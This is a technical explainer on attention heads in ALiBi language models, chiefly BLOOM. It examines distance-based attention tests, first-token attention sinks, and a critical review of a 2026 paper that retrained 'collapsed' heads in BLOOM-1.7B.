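The effect on the model's predictions is harder to interpret. This head always had its bias during training, so if removing the bias raises the loss, the reason may only be that later layers receive unfamiliar activations. Smaller changes, such as making the slope 10% steeper or gentler, reduce this problem. Even then, an unchanged loss doesn't prove that the head's bias is unimportant, because other heads may perform the same function.

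### Lengthening the gap between two tokens

Another test keeps the same two tokens and changes only the distance between them. The analyst inserts neutral text between them and measures the change in the log-odds of attending to the earlier token rather than the query's own token. With a slope of 0.0156, the bias alone should lower the log-odds by 1.56 nats for 100 extra tokens. If they fall by only 0.2, the earlier token's content term must have risen by 1.36 nats relative to that of the query's own token, or about 0.014 nats per added token. Log-odds are better than attention weights for this test because the weights would also change with 100 more keys in the row.

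This test avoids the problem of related words, but the query comes after the inserted text, so its residual stream may contain information from that text. The analyst should average the results over several different fillers. A test with one pair of tokens is also weak evidence about other pairs.

Changing the distance between two tokens always changes the absolute position of at least one of them. Inserting new text between them moves the query further from the start, while moving existing text from before the pair into the gap leaves the query in place and moves the key closer to the start. If both edits have the same effect on the content term, it probably depends on distance. If the effects differ, it also depends on absolute position, and a single effective slope doesn't describe the head.

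### What researchers have measured in ALiBi models

The closest published test is by Herasimchyk and colleagues, who set all content terms to zero in their calculation for five ALiBi models. This leaves only the mask, the slopes and each layer's measured share of attention in the residual stream. They averaged the heads in each layer, combined the layers and compared the result with each token's influence on the prediction, measured from gradients on 1,000 web texts of 256 tokens. The numbers below are the average distance, as a fraction of the text's length, that the calculated influence would have to move to match the measured influence.

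| Model | Without the residual connection | With measured attention shares |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-RW-7B | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| MPT-7B | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| MPT-30B | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| BLOOM | 0.65 | 0.11 |

The match is very good for a calculation that ignores token identity, but it doesn't show that the content terms have no distance trend. The two columns use the same attention matrices, so the whole improvement comes from the residual connection. Averaging over heads also lets a rising trend in one head cancel a falling one in another. In a text of 256 tokens, the smallest slope lowers a logit by at most 1 nat, so it is hard to tell whether content cancels it. For BLOOM, an error of 0.11 still means the influence is off by 28 tokens on average.

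None of these studies fits a distance trend to the content term of a single ALiBi head, and quite possibly nobody has published such a fit. Ruscio and colleagues' regressions on rotary models use a similar method, but rotary scores have no separate bias to compare the trend with. The 1.3-billion-parameter models that Haviv and colleagues released would be a good place to start. In the model without a position encoding, any preference for close tokens has to come from the content terms, so fitting the trend in both that model and the ALiBi model would show how much of this preference the fixed slopes provide instead.

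## What studies of BLOOM and other ALiBi models found

Most published research on individual heads in trained ALiBi models concerns BLOOM. The main finding is that a third or more of the heads in the smaller BLOOM models put most of their attention on the first token of the text. These heads have gentle slopes, although the paper that reports the finding attributes it to steep ones.

### Why BLOOM uses ALiBi

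BigScience, an open research workshop, trained BLOOM and its smaller versions on the same data, which covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. The team had a budget of one million GPU hours and had to choose a design before training BLOOM. In *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared position encodings in models with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 112 billion tokens of web text in sequences of 2,048 tokens. They tested the models on 27 tasks without giving examples in the prompt. Guessing would score 33.3% on average.

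| Position encoding | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 41.23% |
| Rotary | 41.46% |
| Learned embeddings | 41.71% |
| ALiBi | 43.70% |

ALiBi leads by 2 points, while the other three are within half a point of each other. For comparison, switching to a better training corpus gained about 1.1 points, and changing the MLP's activation function gained 0.16. None of the tests used texts longer than the training length, so ALiBi's advantage here doesn't come from extrapolation. The *BLOOM* paper also reports that ALiBi made training smoother.

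The table has no error bars, and Ofir Press, who co-invented ALiBi, also co-wrote the paper. Later results are closer. In the small models that Schröder and colleagues trained, ALiBi scored 1.2 points higher than rotary encoding on common-sense tasks, but 0.3 lower on question answering and 0.5 lower on language tasks. ALiBi's advantage in the BigScience test may therefore depend on model size, data or choice of tasks.

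### Heads that attend to the first token

In March 2026 Palmer Schallon, an independent researcher, published *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*. The diagnosis in the first part of the paper uses a simple measure. Schallon runs a prompt of T tokens through the model and averages each head's attention weight on position 0 over all queries:

(1/T) × Σ a(t, 0), for t from 0 to T − 1

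A head counts as healthy if this average is at most 0.5 and as a sink if it is higher. The paper calls a head dead if the average is above 0.95. A second measure, the entropy of the attention weights, shows how widely the head spreads its attention.

Even a head that attends equally to every available key scores above zero, because the first query can only attend to itself, the second has two keys, and so on. The average for such a head is 0.09 on a 50-token prompt and 0.29 on a 10-token prompt. A score above 0.5 is therefore far above what equal attention would give, unless the prompt is only a few tokens long. The paper doesn't state its prompt length.

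These are the results for the four models. The paper numbers heads from zero, so H9 is the tenth head in its layer.

| Model | Heads per layer | Heads dominated by the first position | Where they are concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 16 | 44% | H9 to H15 |
| BLOOM-1.7B | 16 | 36% | H9 to H15 |
| BLOOM-3B | 32 | 38% | H20 to H30 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 32 | 31% | H21 to H30 |

In BLOOM-1.7B, 139 of the 384 heads are sinks or dead, and another three have unusually low entropy. These heads are concentrated in H9 to H15 of layers 5 to 22, where the paper selects 108 of the 126 heads (86%) for repair. If all 108 are sinks or dead, only 31 of the model's other 258 heads (12%) are.

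Schallon also reports that the scores have two peaks, one near 0 and one above 0.8, with very few heads in between, which would make the exact threshold unimportant. But the paper's later figures for H5 don't fit that description. In layers 5 to 22, all 18 H5 heads score between 0.166 and 0.666. The paper lists nine of these scores individually, and raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 would reclassify three of the nine. Two peaks may still be a fair summary of all 384 heads, but the heads with moderate slopes seem to fall between them.

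#### The slopes are the wrong way round

Schallon attributes the pattern to these heads having the steepest distance penalties, which penalize distant tokens too heavily and leave position 0 as the least penalized option. The paper's formula contradicts this. With heads numbered from zero, the slope is 2^(−8(h+1)/n), which decreases as h increases. The paper's table lists slopes of 0.7071 for H0 and 0.0039 for H15, so H15 has the gentlest slope in the layer.

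The two bands start at similar slopes:

H9 of 16 heads: 2^(−8 × 10/16) = 2^(−5) = 0.031

H20 of 32 heads: 2^(−8 × 21/32) = 2^(−5.25) = 0.026

In BLOOM-7.1B, the band starts at H21, which has a slope of 0.022. First-position attention therefore becomes common in all four models once the slope falls to about 0.02 or 0.03.

The second part of the explanation, that position 0 has a penalty of 0, is also mistaken. Under ALiBi, the first token has the largest penalty of any key. The error may come from the Hugging Face code, which Schallon used to verify the slopes and which gives the first token a bias of 0 and later tokens positive biases. For a query at position 100 in H15, the first token's score before the bias must be 0.39 nats higher than the query token's own for the two to get equal attention. The bias works against first-position attention in every head, but it is weakest in the heads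 where such attention is most common.

#### Why gentle heads might do it

A more likely explanation involves the softmax, which makes each head's attention weights add up to one. A head therefore has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. If the first token has a small value vector, attention to it adds little to the residual stream, which makes it a good place for unused attention. Only heads with gentle ALiBi slopes can attend to it from anywhere in the text with little penalty.

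Suppose, for illustration, that in every head the first token's content term is 6 nats higher than every other key's. The last two columns give the resulting score on Schallon's measure.

| Head, of 16 | Slope | Penalty at distance 50 | Score on 50 tokens | Score on 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H0 | 0.707 | 35 nats | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| H5 | 0.125 | 6.3 nats | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| H9 | 0.031 | 1.6 nats | 0.91 | 0.09 |
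| H15 | 0.0039 | 0.2 nats | 0.94 | 0.31 |

All four heads have the same preference for the first token, yet on the short prompt one looks healthy, one is in between and two look collapsed. This resembles the pattern in BLOOM, including the intermediate scores for H5, but it isn't evidence for the explanation because the 6 nats are arbitrary and the length of the real prompt is unknown.

Gentle heads might also favour the first token for another reason. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that attending to the first token keeps a model from mixing its tokens together too much. A head with a slope of 0.0039 would average over hundreds of tokens if its attention didn't depend on content, while the steepest head mostly mixes two or three. Gentle heads may therefore benefit more from attending to the first token, as well as incurring a smaller distance penalty when they do.

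Both explanations are inferred from the slopes, and nobody seems to have tested either on an ALiBi model. They also don't explain why the band in the two 32-head models ends at H30, leaving out H31, the head with the gentlest slope. H31 has the same slope as H15 in the smaller models, and H15 is in the band. The table may contain an error, since according to the paper's text the band extends to the last head. If the table is right, H31 does something else, and slope alone doesn't determine what a head does.

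Several tests are possible:

- Repeat the measurement on prompts of 50, 200 and 1,000 tokens. If the penalty matters, scores should fall on longer prompts, and H9 should drop well before H15. They would stay high only if the first token's content advantage is very large. At distance 1,000, H9 needs 31 nats just to cancel its penalty.
- Apply the measure to models with other slopes. Schröder and colleagues trained one set with slopes from 0.17 to 0.68 and another from 0.021 to 0.043. The first set should have few sinks on long texts, while the second could have them in any head.
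- Train an ALiBi model with an extra key that has no distance penalty and a value of zero. If steep heads put attention on this key too, they had only lacked access to the first token. If they ignore it, they had no use for one.

### What the first token is in BLOOM

The paper calls its measure "BOS mass", after the beginning-of-sequence token that many models place before every text. BLOOM's vocabulary has such a token, but the usual tokenizer doesn't insert it. A unit test by Hugging Face (2022) checks that "The quick brown fox" followed by an end-of-text marker is encoded as four word tokens and the marker, with nothing in front.

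The start token was also practically absent from BLOOM's training. In a discussion on the model's web page, Muennighoff (2022), a member of BigScience, asked whether pre-training had ever used it. He said that, as far as he knew, only the end marker was used, and that it came after documents. Another member replied that the training data might contain a few accidental occurrences of the start token.

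So unless Schallon added a start token by hand, the heads were attending to the first ordinary word or word piece of the prompt. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* makes this plausible. It reports that models trained without a start token attend to whatever token comes first, though slightly less than models trained with one do. If a model always had a start token in training, it loses its first-position attention when that token is missing.

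The choice of software can change first-position scores. In Keras, another machine-learning library, the *BloomCausalLMPreprocessor* adds the start token by default. An analyst who uses it measures attention to a token that almost never appeared in BLOOM's training data, and every other token shifts by one position. Anyone comparing first-position scores across studies should check the token IDs given to the model.

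Without a start token, only later layers can distinguish the first position, because the causal mask makes the first token's residual stream develop differently from the rest.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes the first-token attention sink in Llama-3-8B. (This is a different Gu from the one who compared additive and multiplicative encodings.) From an early layer on, the first token's residual stream vector has a much larger norm than any other token's and is concentrated in a few coordinates. Layer normalisation preserves this concentration, which gives the first token a key that points in nearly the same direction as most queries. Its value vectors are small. BLOOM may work the same way, but these measurements come from models with other position encodings.

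#### A text made of one repeated token

Gu and colleagues also prove that first-position attention disappears in an ALiBi model if every token is the same. The value vectors in the first layer are then all equal, so any weighted average of them is that same vector. All positions therefore leave the layer with identical residual streams, and the same argument applies to each later layer.

When BLOOM's input is a single repeated token, all content terms in a row are equal in every layer, so each head's attention is exactly its positional kernel, rescaled to add up to one. An analyst can therefore read every head's slope from its attention weights, up to rounding. This would reveal a mistake in the order of the slopes, such as the one in Schallon's explanation.

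### Does ALiBi cause first-position attention?

The best evidence comes from small models that Gu and colleagues trained from scratch with different position encodings. Each model had 10 layers with 8 heads each and about 60 million non-embedding parameters, and was trained on 5 billion tokens. A head counts as having an attention sink if its average weight on the first token exceeds 0.3 on 64-token texts without a start token.

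| Position encoding | Heads with a sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| None | 20.35% | 3.81 |
| ALiBi | 20.78% | 3.71 |
| Sinusoidal embeddings | 32.73% | 3.74 |
| Learned embeddings | 33.13% | 3.79 |

The ALiBi model has almost the same share of attention sinks as the model with no position encoding, so sinks don't require ALiBi. Its small difference from the rotary model isn't meaningful, because other training settings matter much more. In the rotary model, raising the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, from 0 to 0.5 increased the share from 15.20% to 41.08%.

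The same comparison found sinks in 35.53% of heads with a T5-style bias, but this figure is probably not informative about T5. The model trained badly, with a loss of 5.45. The paper's formula adds the bucket number itself to the logit, and this number rises to 31 at long distances. T5 uses the bucket number only to look up a learned bias. If the code followed the formula, it gave distant tokens an advantage of up to 31 nats, which would explain both the poor training and the attention to the start of the text.

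Large rotary models have far more sinks than BLOOM. On the same measure, Gu and colleagues find sinks in 92% of the heads in Llama-2-7B, 97% in Mistral-7B and 99% in Llama-3-8B. The figure for BLOOM-7.1B is 31%. The thresholds, prompts and training data differ, so the gap could be smaller than it looks. Still, the gap is hard to reconcile with the claim that ALiBi makes heads collapse. If anything, steep slopes may keep some heads from attending to the first token.

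Two further experiments support the idea that sinks hold unused attention. When Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra learned key with a value of zero, the share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 18.18% to 0.00%, and 73.34% of heads had one on the extra key instead. When they replaced the softmax with a function whose weights don't have to add up to one, the first-token share fell to 0.44%. In a model with a billion parameters, this second change reduced that share from 45.11% to 2.46% but slightly raised the loss.

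They also found that limiting attention to a short window prevents sinks. A steep ALiBi head works much like a short window, so this fits the explanation based on gentle slopes. The evidence is indirect, though, because they applied the windows to the whole model and gave no figures for individual slopes in the ALiBi model.

#### What to do with these heads in circuit analysis

Even when a large weight on the first token makes a head look as if it does little else, the ratios between the other weights are unaffected, because the log-odds of two keys don't depend on any third key. If the first token gets 0.9 of the attention and two others get 0.06 and 0.04, the analyst can drop the first token and divide the rest by 0.1, which gives 0.6 and 0.4. The head would have these same weights if it couldn't attend to the first token, and the usual sum of content and bias explains them.

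The weight on the first token is then a separate quantity that determines how strongly the head acts on the other tokens at a given query. This weight may be low exactly at the queries where another token matches the pattern the head responds to. An average over all queries, like the one in the BLOOM study, does not show this.

### Retraining the heads

Schallon went on to retrain the affected heads in BLOOM-1.7B. The method has four steps:

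1. Replace the query, key and value weights of each chosen head with random numbers.
2. Set its output weights to zero, so that at first the head adds nothing to the residual stream.
3. Freeze everything else in the model.
4. Train the chosen heads on a small amount of text.

The first pass retrained 108 heads from H9 to H15, and the second retrained another 39. Of the 384 heads, 242 were healthy at the start, 341 after the first pass and 379 after the second. The training text was the author's own curated collection, which included a lot of code and philosophy. A control repeated the first pass with 541,000 tokens from C4, a standard collection of web text, and all 108 heads recovered too.

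| Model | "Training" perplexity | 12 held-out prompts | 50 texts from C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BLOOM-1.7B | 16.99 | 21.45 | 32.42 |
| First pass, curated text | 15.13 | 27.52 | not reported |
| Both passes, curated text | 15.10 | 28.76 | 74.11 |
| First pass, C4 | 20.80 | 29.59 | 29.30 |

The model retrained on curated text got better at that kind of text and worse at everything else. Some of its outputs contained stray HTML tags, and it sometimes answered French prompts with Python code. The model retrained on C4 improved by 9.6% on other C4 texts but did 38% worse on the 12 prompts. Schallon interprets the losses as specialization and the gains as new capacity from the repaired heads.

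The perplexities don't support the second half of that interpretation. Further training on C4 could easily improve a model's perplexity on C4 even if it repaired no heads. The paper reports that none of the same heads recovered after 15 epochs of ordinary training without the random restart, but it gives no perplexity for that run, so there is no way to tell how much of the 9.6% comes from the repaired heads. The C4 test is also very small, with 4,024 tokens, or about 80 per text.

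What the paper means by "training perplexity" is also unclear. For the C4 model, it rose from 20.80 after three epochs to 36.31 or more later. The paper attributes the rise to overfitting, but overfitting lowers a model's perplexity on its training text, so the figure was probably measured on other text.

#### Did the heads recover?

A head counts as healthy if no more than half of its attention goes to the first token. Random weights don't systematically direct attention to the first token, so a restarted head may well pass this test before any training. The count of healthy heads therefore shows only that a few epochs of training didn't make the restarted heads concentrate on the first token again.

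The scores after retraining fit this reading. In another experiment, Schallon restarted 18 H5 heads, most of which had been healthy. Their listed scores afterwards were between 0.021 and 0.079. With a slope of 0.125 and equal content terms, a head would score 0.057 on a 50-token prompt and 0.029 on a 100-token one. The retrained heads may have learned something useful, but their first-position scores don't distinguish them from heads with no content preferences. Switching them off again and measuring how much the loss rises could show whether they do useful work.

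This experiment also produced the paper's most striking number, a training perplexity of 12.70, 25% below the original model's. The model reached this after 42 training steps, but after about one epoch its perplexity was above the original level again. The paper gives no held-out perplexity for this model, and the result comes from a single run.

#### Which weights were trained

One of the paper's parameter counts also doesn't match its head counts. Each head in BLOOM-1.7B has about 1.05 million weights, in four matrices of 2,048 × 128. The 39 heads of the second pass therefore have about 41 million weights, which agrees with the reported 40 million. The 108 heads of the first pass should have about 113 million, but the paper reports 302 million, which is the number of weights in all 16 heads in each of layers 5 to 22.

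The count may include weights that the method had frozen. If the first pass did train all of them, other results would need a new explanation. The paper reports that 76 of about 200 heads outside the repaired band changed their first-position score by more than 0.05, and attributes this to changes in the residual stream. That explanation is convincing only if those heads' own weights stayed the same.

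All 108 retrained heads recovered in the first pass, but the number of healthy heads rose by only 99, so at least nine other heads must have stopped being healthy. Schallon mentions two, both in the last layer. If the weights of the newly unhealthy heads really were frozen, the retrained heads changed the residual stream enough to turn them into sinks, and a head's attention to the first position depends partly on what other heads do.

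The study has one author and covers one repaired model. Its code and checkpoints are public, so others could check the weights and add the missing controls.

### Removing heads

Most research on whether heads that attend to the first position are useful has used other models. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) removes heads one at a time and finds that removing those with a high first-token score consistently has little effect. In deeper layers, the higher a head's score, the smaller the effect of removing it tends to be. According to Schallon, the study tested Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3, none of which uses ALiBi.

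Schallon accepts that removing such heads has little effect on performance, but argues that they are dormant rather than redundant, because retraining can make them useful. Both claims can be true, since a head can contribute almost nothing now and still be trainable, just as one could add new heads to a model and train those. Tests also show that a head is removable only for what they measure. For example, removing a head that finds rare repetitions would hardly affect results on a test that contains no repetitions.

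For ALiBi models, a removal test should separate slope from first-position attention, since the two are correlated in BLOOM. H9 to H15 include some healthy heads, and there are sinks elsewhere. Removing sinks and healthy heads that have the same slope, then comparing the effects, would show which of the two properties predicts a head's importance. There may be no published test of this kind. The closest is the comparison by Schröder and colleagues, in which models without the gentlest slopes did worse at finding a sentence in a long document. But those models were trained from scratch, so the remaining heads could adapt during training.

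### Other ALiBi models

Even less has been published on other ALiBi models. The published work on MPT and Falcon-RW covers underflow, retrieval and influence averaged over heads. There may be no map of individual heads in MPT, Falcon-RW or Baichuan-13B comparable to the one for BLOOM.

We can at least use the usual slope schedule to predict specifically what such a map would show. If attention to the first position becomes common at slopes of about 0.031 and below, it should appear in the following heads, numbered from one.

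| Model | Heads per layer | Heads with a slope of 0.031 or less |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M, BLOOM-1.7B | 16 | 10 to 16 |
| MPT-7B | 32 | 20 to 32 |
| Falcon-RW-7B | 64 | 40 to 64 |
| BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | 112 | 40 to 64 and 105 to 112 |

In the four models that Schallon measured, slopes fall steadily from the first head to the last, so a band at the end of the list could reflect either the slope or something else about the order of the heads. The largest BLOOM model would be the most informative test because it has 112 heads and its slope schedule starts again at head 65, which has a slope of 0.96. If the slope is responsible, there should be two separate bands with 40 mostly healthy heads between them. One short prompt would be enough to look for this gap, but running a model of that size takes far more hardware than the single consumer graphics card that Schallon used.
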